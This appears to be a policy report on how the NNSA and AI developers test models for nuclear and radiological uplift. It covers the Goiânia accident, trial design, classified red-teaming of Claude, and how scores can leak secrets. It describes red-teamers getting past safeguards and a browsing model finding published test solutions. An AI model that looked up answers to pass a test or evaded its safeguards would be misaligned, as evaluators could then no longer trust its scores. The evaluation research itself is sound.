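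The 1987 accident in Goiania, Brazil, was one of the worst radiological accidents on record and gives some idea of what a dirty bomb might do. The main account is *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A private clinic in the city of Goiânia moved around the end of 1985 and left a radiotherapy machine behind without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987 two people removed the machine's caesium source for scrap, not knowing what it was. The material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look at it, and several families took home fragments the size of rice grains. After people fell ill, one of them suspected the source and took what was left of it to the public health department.

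Four people died and 28 suffered radiation burns. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people, in a city of about a million, and found contamination on or inside 249 of them, or roughly one in 450. About three-quarters of those monitored had come on their own because they feared radiation.

The clean-up lasted until March 1988 and involved more than 700 workers, according to the IAEA's bulletin. They demolished seven houses, removed topsoil and filled more than 275 lorries with waste. Some residents faced discrimination, even from relatives, and sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cloth, fell by a quarter. But Brazil's nuclear commission also found that about 90% of the city's inhabitants had no significant decline in their living standards or circumstances at work.

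Part of the cost came from the response. Under political and social pressure, the authorities set limits for action at about a tenth of the lowest levels that international bodies recommended. The IAEA blames these strict limits for the large volume of waste. Chernobyl had happened the year before, and Brazilians associated the two accidents.

The Goiânia accident is an imperfect guide to an attack, and is better evidence about disruption and clean-up than about the number of deaths to expect. People handled the source for days because nobody had warned them, and some got the material on their skin and ate with contaminated hands. After an explosion, responders with radiation detectors would probably recognise the danger much sooner, so fewer people might receive such high doses. But an attacker could choose the time and place, and the public would know it was deliberate.

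The case is also relevant to uplift because the people who spread the contamination had no technical help and did not even know that the material was radioactive. They could do so much damage because a strong source was sitting unguarded in a derelict building.

### Counting deaths or counting costs

Estimates for deliberate attacks also show few deaths from radiation and very large costs. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) cites two studies in which Sandia modelled dirty bombs of different sizes. A large device would cause about $30 billion in damage and 1,500 deaths, while a much smaller one would cause $24 billion and 800 deaths. All of these deaths would come from the evacuation, and radiation would kill nobody immediately.

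By comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had killed at least 70,000 people by the end of 1945. The Sandia deaths also depend heavily on how officials respond, since a calmer evacuation or advice to stay indoors might prevent many of them.

Even a small release can be expensive. In 2019, a leak from a radioactive source contaminated a research building at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. FEDagent's *GAO Wants Congress to Force NRC to Act on "Dirty Bomb" Recommendations* reports $156 million in damage and more than 80 affected research programmes.

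US agencies disagree about how much weight to give economic and social damage. The NRC bases its security rules on prompt deaths and on health effects that appear above a known dose, while NNSA and Homeland Security also count economic and social damage. GAO has pressed the NRC since 2019 to change its approach, and the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) also recommends that regulators consider economic and social effects. As of April 2025, the NRC still disagreed and maintained that its existing rules keep sources safe and secure.

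The same disagreement would affect a test of an AI model. Suppose a model improves a plan that would kill nobody but would close a business district for a year. An examiner who counts only deaths would find no uplift, while one who counts economic costs would find a great deal. NNSA would have to settle this before scoring any answers, and its own view of radiological risk suggests that it should count economic costs.

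### What a radiological test would compare

The most direct test is a trial with volunteers whose education and experience resemble those of likely attackers. Researchers randomly assign them to use either ordinary search or search plus the model. Both groups get the same tasks and time, and experts grade the work without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

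The group without the model needs careful supervision. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so researchers would have to turn these off, or both groups would be using AI. They might also include a third group with an older public model, to measure how much more the new one helps.

The number of volunteers a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If 20% succeed with search alone and 50% with the model, about 40 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the model raises success only from 20% to 30%, the trial needs about 290 in each group. Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. A small trial that finds no uplift may therefore have missed a modest effect.

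A radiological trial could conceivably include several hundred people because most of the material is unclassified, so the volunteers and many of the graders would not need clearances. It would be hard to find enough cleared experts to grade the answers in a comparable nuclear trial.

Choosing the tasks is harder. The chance of an attack is roughly a product of three things:

P(attack) = P(attempt) × P(getting a source) × P(using it without being stopped)

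Questions about radiation physics mainly test the last of these, where lack of knowledge was probably never much of an obstacle, so a model could answer them very well without making an attack more likely. To test the limiting step, testers need specialists in licensing and physical security to judge whether a model's advice would have helped someone defeat the controls on sources. Those answers are sensitive even if unclassified, so a small, vetted team should do this part.

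Volunteers also shouldn't write real attack plans, because several hundred plans graded by experts would be dangerous to keep. Researchers can give them harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as working through unfamiliar regulations or finding the error in a safety calculation. But success on a substitute task is weaker evidence about the real one.

Insiders need a separate comparison because an employee who works with radioactive sources already has access and training, so a model might add almost nothing to her technical knowledge. It could still encourage her or help with planning. The trial should also allow for negative uplift, since a model might give wrong advice or talk someone out of an attack.

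For routine use, testers could run a cheaper automated version that asks the model and a search engine the same questions and compares the answers. They could then save the trial with people for models that do much better than the search engine.

### Securing sources or testing models

NNSA was trying to keep radioactive sources away from attackers long before it tested AI models. NNSA says its Off-Site Source Recovery Program has been removing unwanted sources since 1997. Its Office of Radiological Security helps owners guard the sources they still use and pays for alarms and other improvements.

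The office also tries to make some sources unnecessary. Many hospitals and laboratories use caesium irradiators, machines that expose blood or research samples to radiation, but X-ray machines can do much of this work. Under NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project*, the government removes the old machine for free and pays up to half the price of an X-ray machine. The free removal saves the owner at least $500,000. More than three-quarters of the country's self-shielded caesium irradiators are gone or under contract for removal, and NNSA aims to eliminate those used for blood by the end of 2027.

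NNSA (2026) announced in July that North Dakota had become the 14th state or territory without high-risk quantities of caesium-137. Two months earlier, it had removed Lebanon's last caesium blood irradiator. Participation in the American programme is voluntary, as it is in AI testing.

There is a strong case for spending the next dollar on this work rather than on model tests. Nobody can make a dirty bomb without radioactive material. Removing a source from a poorly guarded building protects against everyone who might have stolen it, whether or not they use an AI model. The benefit is also easy to verify, because the source is gone. A model test reduces risk only if a developer acts on the result, and even then, a user refused by one company's model can try another company's or run an open-weight model.

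But source removal has limits. The National Academies found that the number of high-risk sources in the United States had grown by about 30% in 12 years. For some uses, such as calibrating radiation instruments, the sources have no obvious replacement. In some poorer countries, hospitals that switched to other cancer treatments lacked the trained staff and equipment to run them, and patients suffered. Removal can also go wrong, as in the Harborview leak, which happened while a contractor was removing an irradiator for NNSA.

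Those limits are the first reason to test models. Millions of sources will remain in use for decades, many in countries where NNSA has little influence, and a new model can reach users in most of those countries on the day of its release. Testing is also cheap compared with removing sources. NNSA has not published what its radiological tests cost, but if one cost $2 million, the same money would pay to remove four irradiators at most. Test results could also improve physical security. If testers found that models were good at exposing a particular weakness in the controls, regulators could fix it, which would also stop people who use untested models.

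Securing radioactive sources should probably get most of the money because it directly addresses the limiting step. A modest testing programme also seems worthwhile, particularly since NNSA already has the computers and access to models for its nuclear work. It would not be worthwhile if it took radiation specialists away from source security or if developers ignored the results.

### What is public about the tests

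NNSA has not published any results from a radiological test of an AI model. The government has not said which models it tested for this risk, what it asked them, or whether any gave more help than a search engine.

Officials have said that radiological risk is part of their work on AI, but not whether NNSA has a separate test for it. In 2024 Wendin Smith told Axios that there was a national security imperative to test whether AI outputs could represent "nuclear or radiological risks". The Department of Energy's description of NNSA's testing also includes radiological risk.

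Anthropic describes its partnership with NNSA more narrowly, as an assessment of "nuclear proliferation risks". Proliferation normally refers to the spread of nuclear weapons and the means to make them, which would exclude dirty bombs. However, *Morning Briefing* (2025), from the trade publication Exchange Monitor, linked the resulting classifier to information about dirty bombs. Anthropic may have covered both, but this is unclear from its description of the partnership.

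Companies' own reports provide little information about radiological tests. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but the tests in it concern biology, such as virology problems and attempts to evade DNA-order screening. A reader who saw only the heading might think Anthropic had reported a radiological result.

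### One score or two

Biden's 2024 memorandum left NNSA free to report nuclear and radiological results together. Combining them makes some sense because both subjects involve radiation, the same laboratories have experts in both, and a busy official may prefer one clear warning.

A combined score can hide a large change in radiological capability. Suppose a test has 90 nuclear questions and 10 radiological ones. An older model correctly answers 18 of the nuclear questions and 2 of the radiological ones, for a score of 20%. A newer model still answers 18 nuclear questions correctly but gets 9 radiological ones right, for a score of 27%. An official who saw only the combined score would see a slight increase, although the radiological score had risen from 20% to 90%.

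Weighting the questions by harm doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which harm one counts. *Radiological Dispersion Device*, an archived Federal Emergency Management Agency page, describes terrorist use of a dirty bomb as "far more likely" than use of a nuclear explosive. Suppose the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 for a terrorist nuclear explosion and 1 in 1,000 for a dirty bomb; both numbers are invented. Suppose also that the explosion would kill 200,000 people and do $1 trillion in damage, and that Sandia's estimates for the smaller dirty bomb are right.

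| | Expected deaths per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 2 | $10 million |
| Dirty bomb | 0.8 | $24 million |

The nuclear explosion is worse by deaths, but the dirty bomb is worse by cost. Weighting the score by deaths alone would largely ignore the dirty bomb, which is the likelier attack, while weighting it by cost alone would underweight an explosion that could destroy a city. Many people would also want to give the nuclear explosion extra weight because it could lead to a war, which these figures leave out.

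Separate scores would also point to different remedies. A high radiological score should be reported to the developer and to the people who license and guard radioactive sources, while a high nuclear score might interest those who watch for secret weapons programmes.

Separate scores would also be easier to share. A combined score might have to stay classified because of its nuclear part. NNSA could give a separate radiological score, with at least some of the reasons for it, to engineers without clearances, who could use it to improve the model's safeguards.

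## Red-teaming AI models in classified facilities

NNSA's experts have to question a model somewhere they can lawfully discuss classified information before NNSA can score its answers. Most public information about how they do this comes from Anthropic, which has described the tests of Claude to journalists, in a blog post and in its system cards (the reports on abilities and risks that it publishes with new models). The 2024 memorandum, since rescinded, adds some detail about the kinds of test NNSA was told to prepare, but it doesn't prove that anyone ran them.

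### The tests of Claude

Axios reported that NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic has also dated the partnership to that month, but its system cards say February 2024. Both dates could be right if the two sides reached an agreement in February and then took two months to put the model in place.

Claude 3 Sonnet was less capable than Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released alongside it in March 2024, so a reassuring result for Sonnet would have been only weak evidence that Opus was safe. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic announced that June, and was due to run through February 2025. Claude 3 Sonnet was already public when the tests began, so the results could help Anthropic improve its safeguards and later models but came too late to affect that release.

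Anthropic told Axios it believed NNSA's test of Claude was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, helped Anthropic prepare Claude for government use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a 2013 partnership with the intelligence agencies led Amazon to build secure computing systems for classified and top secret data. NNSA may therefore have tested Claude in Amazon's classified cloud rather than on a weapons laboratory's own computers. In its blog post, Anthropic described the location only as "a secure environment".

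According to Anthropic, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year before the two organizations began developing safeguards together. If that year began in April 2024, the testing continued past the pilot's planned end in February 2025. Anthropic may instead have counted from the February 2024 agreement. NNSA was still evaluating Anthropic's models in August 2025, but the dispute of early 2026 put the work under review.

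Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings. Its public accounts leave out how many experts took part, what they asked, whether Claude gave correct answers about weapons, and whether its safeguards worked. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In August 2025 it offered other developers its approach to building a classifier, rather than the pilot's findings.

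NNSA drew on the red-teaming to give Anthropic a list of risk indicators for that classifier. The list is weak evidence about what Claude knew, because experts who had seen only harmless answers could still have written down worrying questions as a precaution.

### NNSA in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers nuclear and radiological risks in one paragraph. Anthropic runs no internal tests for these risks and relies on NNSA, which shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company to protect sensitive information. Anthropic doesn't publish the results. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 repeats the paragraph almost word for word.

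According to both cards, the partnership covers radiological as well as nuclear risks, which Anthropic's blog post had left unclear. But the paragraph concerns Anthropic's models in general, so it doesn't show that NNSA tested Opus 4.5 or finished testing it before its release.

The same card is much more informative about biology. For example, Anthropic asked experts with PhDs to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and those who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. The card describes the time limit, the scoring and the earlier models' results, so an outside biologist could dispute the conclusion.

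Anthropic also judged in November 2025 that its models were "significantly far away" from its threshold for helping state weapons programmes. That threshold then included nuclear weapons, but the evidence in the card is about biology. NNSA's metrics may also have supported the judgement, but readers cannot check this.

### How a classified test works

A full test would probably have seven steps. The table shows which steps Anthropic or Axios has described and which are inferred only from the memorandum's instructions or secrecy law.

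| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | Documented, without the terms | Anthropic |
| Access to the model in a secure environment | Documented, without the technical details | Anthropic and Axios |
| Questioning by NNSA's experts | Documented | Anthropic and Axios |
| Automated question sets | Inferred | White House memorandum |
| Tests with ordinary safeguards and with modifications | Inferred | White House memorandum |
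| Review for classification | Mostly inferred | Secrecy law |
| Summary for the developer | Documented, without the contents | Anthropic |

Before testing begins, the company and NNSA have to agree on which version of the model NNSA will test, who may see the questions and results, and what happens to the government's copy afterwards. They also have to agree on whether NNSA may modify the model, since a company might accept a week of questions but object to a laboratory retraining its most valuable product.

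For unclassified questions, testers can use the model on the developer's own servers. Classified questions require an accredited system, which officials have formally approved for information up to a certain level of classification. Such a system normally has no connection to the public internet. Someone copies the model's weights onto it, and nothing can be taken off without permission. Answering questions doesn't change a model's weights, so a model such as Claude would not learn secrets from an ordinary test. But the system may keep a record of the conversations, which would be classified at the same level as what the experts typed.

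Isolation may also make the model look less capable than it is. In some of its biology tests, Anthropic gives Claude search and research tools to bring out its full capability. A model on an isolated network can't search the web, but someone using the public version could. NNSA could partly make up for this by loading a large library of public documents onto the same network.

An expert red-teamer with a security clearance might pose as an engineer in a secret weapons programme, ask the model for help with a problem and compare its answers with Restricted Data.

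Biology tests of Anthropic's models give some idea of how long red-teaming usually lasts. Staff from the consulting firm Deloitte spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a detailed report instead of giving a score. CAISI had one week for its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it red-teaming. NNSA's testing of Claude lasted a year, far longer than either of these, but it could have involved less work than one intensive month if its sessions were occasional.

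*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main methods of testing for misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials with people. The memorandum required NNSA to prepare for the first two but did not mention uplift trials. NNSA could therefore have met these requirements without directly measuring how much better people do with a model.

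Automated tests also depend on the tester's judgment, because the tester decides how many attempts to allow. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 scored 45% on average in a biology test, but 81% if only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an adversary could not tell which answers were correct. That makes sense for a novice, but a government with its own physicists could check the answers and discard the bad ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30.

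Tests also become too easy as models improve. Human experts average about 22% on a widely used virology test of 322 questions. By May 2025, Anthropic considered the test saturated because even an older Claude model had outscored the experts. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 48%. To keep up with improving models, NNSA would need a steady supply of harder nuclear questions, and the people best able to write them are the experts who do the red-teaming.

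Developers of commercial models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and also run separate programs that check conversations as they happen. If NNSA receives only the model's weights, it gets the refusal training but not those programs, so a test on its own computers may not reproduce what a member of the public would experience. To test the model with all its safeguards, NNSA would need the developer to supply the rest of the system, or it could test the public version with unclassified questions.

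Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a fuller arrangement with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave both model versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents about its defences. The testers found several weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards. NNSA would benefit from the same range of versions, but Anthropic doesn't say in its accounts of the nuclear work whether NNSA had them.

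Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always reveal its full ability. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the final versions of its Claude 4 models scored higher than earlier-tested versions without safeguards. Anthropic therefore ran its automated tests on several versions of the model for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card and reported the highest score. NNSA could also test several versions of a model and report the highest score.

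The memorandum also mentioned fine-tuning. If NNSA fine-tuned a model on secret documents, the new weights could contain secrets, and NNSA would have to guard them accordingly. The test would also show what a weapons laboratory could achieve with the model, which is not very relevant to an adversary who lacks the documents. Fine-tuning on public papers would be more realistic.

Before anything leaves the secure environment, including the questions, answers and experts' notes, an authorized reviewer must decide what is classified. An answer that Claude assembled entirely from public sources could still be Restricted Data. Even a table of scores could reveal which technical problems NNSA considered important. Such decisions also affected the risk indicators, which Anthropic says NNSA prepared at a classification level that allowed the agency to share them.

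The memorandum required an annual assessment for the President, but the developer receives much less information. Anthropic has not defined the "high-level metrics" it gets from NNSA. If they include an overall score for each model, the company can see whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, but its engineers may have to guess which abilities have changed.

### Risk tests and laboratory use

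The same model can run on the same classified computer for a risk test or for a laboratory's own work. In a risk test, experts assess what an adversary could do with the model. Scientists using it for the laboratory's work want help with a calculation or a computer program. They may notice that the model is surprisingly good at weapon physics, but they don't compare its help with what an adversary could get elsewhere, and they may not have been asked to report what they notice.

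Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes a plan from early 2025 to put OpenAI's o1 or a closely related reasoning model on Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer. About 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories would have access to OpenAI's models. Their projects included protecting the power grid and reducing the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on AI safety. The work probably gave OpenAI some useful warnings, but reviewing how government scientists use a model is different from testing what it would do for an adversary.

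Anthropic has also worked with the Energy Department in both ways. Its account of the Genesis Mission lists the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore as separate projects. Anthropic says the Livermore project is for research, including on nuclear deterrence. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* blurs the distinction by describing the partnership with NNSA as a search for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

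The word "testing" can also mislead, because it sometimes means using a model to test something else. In June 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* carried an Associated Press report that intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos model to test secure government computers. The model found weaknesses within hours. The exercise revealed a good deal about Mythos' cyber abilities but nothing about its nuclear knowledge.

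### Evidence on other developers

The evidence that other companies' models have been tested for nuclear risk is much weaker. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI that could lead to classified tests, as does Anthropic. According to NIST, OpenAI's original agreement, from August 2024, covered access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements could give NNSA an opportunity to test a model, but they don't show that it has done so.

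Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, Salem reported. Anthropic signed one too. The contracts were for military use of the models, so they are not evidence of nuclear risk testing.

According to Amazon (2025), a private contractor, Nemesys Insights, tested its Nova models for radiological and nuclear risk. The contractor began with red-teaming exercises on how people outside governments might acquire or use illicit nuclear and radiological materials. It then evaluated the models' answers to set prompts and ran uplift studies. A private firm can do much of this with public information, especially for radiological threats, but it would have the same trouble as Anthropic in checking answers about weapon design.

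Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so NNSA could test them without an agreement with Meta, and possibly without Meta knowing.

The companies also work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of nuclear and radiological threats, including attacks on facilities that process nuclear or radiological materials, and of how to evaluate models for these threats. This work could spread NNSA's methods to companies that don't partner with the agency, as far as it is free to share them.

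NNSA may have tested models other than Claude, although there is no public evidence that it has. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 doesn't require the government or companies to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model. He called the process "productive" but did not mention a nuclear test, and the order behind the framework is mainly about cyber abilities.

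### Protecting weights and questions

Where the model runs determines whether the AI company takes more risk that its weights will be stolen or NNSA takes more risk that the company will see its test questions.

If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it doesn't have to give anyone a copy of the weights. But its staff or equipment could record the questions, which can reveal secrets. For example, an expert who asks a precise question about one step in a process reveals that the step matters. The developer might also train a later model on the questions, even by accident, which would raise that model's score without making it better at related problems.

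If NNSA runs the model on its own classified computers, its questions are much safer, but this creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen. The developer has to trust the government's employees and contractors, and it can't freely inspect the computers. A classified commercial cloud is a compromise, since its operator already handles both government secrets and companies' models, but both sides then have to trust the operator.

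Secrecy also makes it harder to fix problems. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's safeguards, they had direct access to its classifiers' scores for each conversation and were in daily contact with the company during critical periods. The testers could show engineers exactly how they had got past a safeguard. NNSA can do that with an unclassified question, but if the question is classified, it has to describe the problem in general terms or find a harmless example that exposes the same weakness. An engineer may then fix the example and leave the original problem in place.

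Most tests could sensibly begin with unclassified questions on the developer's servers, where NNSA and the developer can work quickly and discuss results. NNSA could then use a copy of the model on a classified system for the questions that require it. This would save effort, but skipping the second stage whenever the first looked reassuring would be risky. A model could do badly on unclassified questions and still help with a problem that only the weapons laboratories would know to ask about.

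### Staff and release schedules

NNSA would not need a large staff to test every important model. Suppose, for illustration, that a test takes four experts ten working days each, including preparation and review. Testing twenty models a year would then take 800 working days, which is the work of fewer than four full-time specialists, and NNSA has far more weapons scientists than that.

Getting the right experts at the right time is difficult. No single expert knows every part of a weapons programme, and the need-to-know rule may prevent experts in one field from seeing the answers in another. The experts also have other duties, while a developer may want to release its model within weeks. If two companies finish new models in the same month, one may have to wait or go without a test.

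Classified work takes longer. If a company gives the government 30 days to test a model, and NNSA spends a week moving it and ten days reviewing the results for secrets, the experts have 13 days left for the test. They would have less time if the weights arrived late or did not run properly on the government's computers.

Anthropic faces the same time pressure even in tests that are not secret. It ran the longer biology tests of Opus 4.5 on an early version because it did not have time to wait for the final one. Automated tests on both versions then gave similar scores, so Anthropic concluded that the earlier results still applied.

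This method is sensible, and NNSA could use it too, but it works only if the automated questions cover the abilities that changed. A model might score the same on short questions but become much better at long projects, and the old red-teaming would then give false reassurance. Anthropic acknowledged that the early version of Claude Sonnet 4 used in one of its trials was probably less capable than the final model.

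Models also change after release. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024, during NNSA's pilot, so the name alone doesn't identify the version NNSA tested. A developer can add web search or other tools without changing the weights, which might make a model that was harmless on its own more useful to someone planning a weapon. NNSA should probably rerun the automated questions after each update and call in the experts only if the scores rise or the model gains a significant new tool.

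### Testing open-weight models

Open-weight models avoid many of these difficulties. NNSA can download one, check the files for malicious software and copy it to a classified computer. It doesn't have to negotiate with the developer and can keep its questions secret. Theft of the weights isn't a concern because they are already public. NNSA can also take as long as it likes to test the model, and the result remains valid for that copy because the developer can't change it.

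The government's experts can modify an open-weight model as freely as an adversary could. Other organisations already do this. Scale AI, for example, built a model for the defence sector from Meta's Llama, according to Axios's article on the Anthropic pilot. NNSA could retrain a model on public technical papers and measure how much its answers improved. It couldn't test every possible modified version, but it could try the most obvious methods and test again when better ones appeared. Large models need expensive computers, which the weapons laboratories already have.

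The disadvantage is that the government can do very little about a bad result. A company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. NNSA could still warn other agencies about the specific kinds of help the model gives, and inspectors or export control officials might be able to respond.

A test would be far more useful while the developer could still change the model or decide not to publish the weights. But NNSA can't download the model before publication, so it needs the developer's cooperation, as it does with Anthropic.

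## The problems of testing against classified knowledge

NNSA's experts can grade a model's answer about weapon design, but they may not be free to explain the grade to the developer. Keeping the answers secret doesn't solve the problem, because questions and grades can also reveal classified information.

### A secret answer key

A company whose staff have no clearances has to grade nuclear answers against the public literature. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the literature is wrong on ten of them, because the people who know better aren't allowed to correct it. A model that repeats the literature scores 100, while a model that has worked out the truth scores 90. The company would wrongly conclude that the more dangerous model is less capable. A grader with a clearance would notice the errors but couldn't tell the company which ten answers to change.

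A secret answer key has one advantage, because a model can't look up the answers online. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, from February 2025, reports that deep research, a system that browses the web and writes reports, often found published solutions to the hacking challenges in its cyber tests. When OpenAI excluded those attempts, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones.

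### Questions that show what matters

Anyone who reads a test's questions learns what its writers think is important, even without seeing the answers. If textbooks describe a process in ten steps and 40 of a test's 100 questions are about step six, a reader can tell that experts expect people to fail at that step.

An examiner can hide the sensitive questions among decoys. In *Hashmarks*, a proposal for scoring models against hidden answers, Bricman (2023) considers a test in which only 10% of the questions are sensitive. A model could score 90% and miss every sensitive question, or score 10% by answering only those correctly. Bricman thinks both results are extremely unlikely. A cautious examiner would still want a separate score for the sensitive questions, but if the test is public, reporting that score would reveal which questions they are.

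Models with web access create a further risk because they may enter a classified question into a search engine. OpenAI turned off browsing for its deep research model during a test that used the company's private code, in case the code leaked onto the internet. NNSA has at least as much reason to disconnect a model from the web during classified tests.

### Grades that confirm

People with security clearances are not allowed to confirm that information in the open literature is classified or accurate. Suppose a journalist sends an official ten guesses. The official denies seven of them and declines to comment on the other three, so the journalist concludes that those three are right. To avoid this, the official must decline to comment on all ten.

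Grading a test involves the same kind of confirmation. Suppose a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions and NNSA tells the company only how many it got right. If the company changes one answer and resubmits, the new score reveals which answer is correct. By repeating this for each question, the company can work out the whole answer key in 21 submissions. Bricman points out that this method would also work against more sophisticated schemes that disclose only the number of correct answers.

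A single score is much safer. The key to 20 yes-or-no questions contains up to 20 bits of information, one per answer. A score can take 21 values, from 0 to 20, so on average it reveals at most log₂(21), or about 4.4 bits. If NNSA reports only "low", "medium" or "high", the limit is about 1.6 bits. But a perfect score confirms every answer. A precise score is therefore riskiest to share when the model does very well on the test, which is also when the developer most needs the result.

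### Public facts in combination

In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. Suppose one paper lists four possible approaches to a problem, another rules out two, and a third rules out one more. Each paper is harmless alone, but together they identify the approach that works.

No reviewer can check every combination in advance. A collection of 1,000 public facts contains about 166 million groups of three, and a person spending one minute on each without a break would need more than 300 years. A model can search for the interesting ones much faster.

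A related problem is that a document that was safe to release 30 years ago might not be safe now that AI can analyse it. In its 2024 memorandum, the White House told the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI might affect their declassification decisions, because AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data.

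Testers therefore have to review each answer as a whole, even if every sentence in it has a public source. They may also have to protect a collection of individually unclassified questions, because three hundred harmless questions in one file could reveal a pattern that no single question does.

### Scores that help an adversary choose

If NNSA announced that one model had scored 20% on its weapons test and another 85%, anyone planning a weapon would know which to use. This would most help small groups without experts, because they couldn't compare the models themselves as a government with its own physicists could. The announcement would do the most harm if the higher-scoring model had open weights, since its developer couldn't add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded.

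Developers already publish scores like these for biology and chemistry. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four models on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge. On the biology questions, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4%, gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, Qwen3-Coder 83.2% and Code World Model 78.1%. An adversary learns little from the top scores because they are so close.

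But the comparison is useful to everyone else because it is evidence that Code World Model contains no more knowledge of these subjects than models people can already get. A developer can't make the same argument about nuclear weapons if the only trustworthy scores are secret.

### If a model produces Restricted Data

A test that finds a dangerous nuclear ability in an AI model also creates a legal problem. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to reconcile three published papers, and the chatbot might correctly work out something that weapon designers have kept secret for decades.

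The born-secret rule applies no matter who produced the information, though the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must designate anything that private people generate without a government contract. The Atomic Energy Act's criminal penalties for communicating Restricted Data depend on whether the person intended to harm the United States or help another country, or had reason to believe the data would be used to do so. A student who asked an innocent question therefore faces little risk of these penalties.

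Only one trial judge has accepted the government's theory that a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data, and that ruling was provisional. The law also doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer is "generated" by the user who asked for it or by the developer whose computers produced it. If the developer was working under a government contract at the time, the special protection for private information might not apply.

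The transcript of a classified test is easy to handle because it is already on an approved system. A transcript on a company's ordinary servers is much harder to handle because backups may contain copies and staff without clearances may have read it during a routine check. The Energy Department could ask the company to delete everything, but the request would suggest that the model's answer was right. A formal designation could attract even more attention, since the department would have to announce it.

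The user also has a copy, perhaps on a phone in another country where US law is hard to enforce. She may have saved it among a dozen wrong answers without knowing which is correct. Officials might do less damage by leaving her alone, because asking for the copy back could show her which answer is right.

The hardest problem is whether the weights themselves are classified. If a model memorised a secret passage during training, the weights are arguably a copy of it. But if the model derived the answer from public facts, the weights may not have contained the secret beforehand. Howard Morland still knew what he had worked out after the 1979 injunction barred *The Progressive* from publishing it.

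A model might also give the answer only once in 10,000 attempts. Bricman notes that a program trying every possible sequence of letters will eventually print the right answer, but nobody would say the program knew it. He suggests treating knowledge as a matter of degree, depending on how efficiently a system narrows down the possibilities. That is sensible for testing but would be awkward in law, where officials have to decide whether a particular file is classified.

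If the government decided that a model's weights were Restricted Data, only people with clearances and a need to know could access them. A company could perhaps move a single unreleased model into a secure building, but nobody could move every copy of an open-weight model that thousands of people had copied.

The White House anticipated some of these problems in its 2024 memorandum, which asked the Energy Department to recommend any corrective action needed to protect Restricted Data. That could have meant changing NNSA's own test computers or a developer's model. President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, but the Atomic Energy Act still applies.

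One possible fix is unlearning, which changes a model's weights so that it loses knowledge of a chosen subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried this on the open-weight model Zephyr-7B. Its score on hazardous biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They used keywords and public papers to specify what to remove, so a developer might be able to do the same for nuclear knowledge without seeing classified information.

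But the method also removed ordinary knowledge of closely related subjects, such as introductory virology. A nuclear version might damage a model's knowledge of reactor physics in the same way. The method doesn't stop people from teaching an open-weight model the removed material again. Someone with a clearance would have to check whether a nuclear version had worked.

These problems give companies a reason not to test too thoroughly. If a company's own staff get a model to produce a correct secret, they may have created Restricted Data on an ordinary office computer.

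### What OpenAI tested without classified information

OpenAI has nevertheless tested several models for nuclear and radiological risk with unclassified information. Its *o1 system card* (December 2024) describes three tests.

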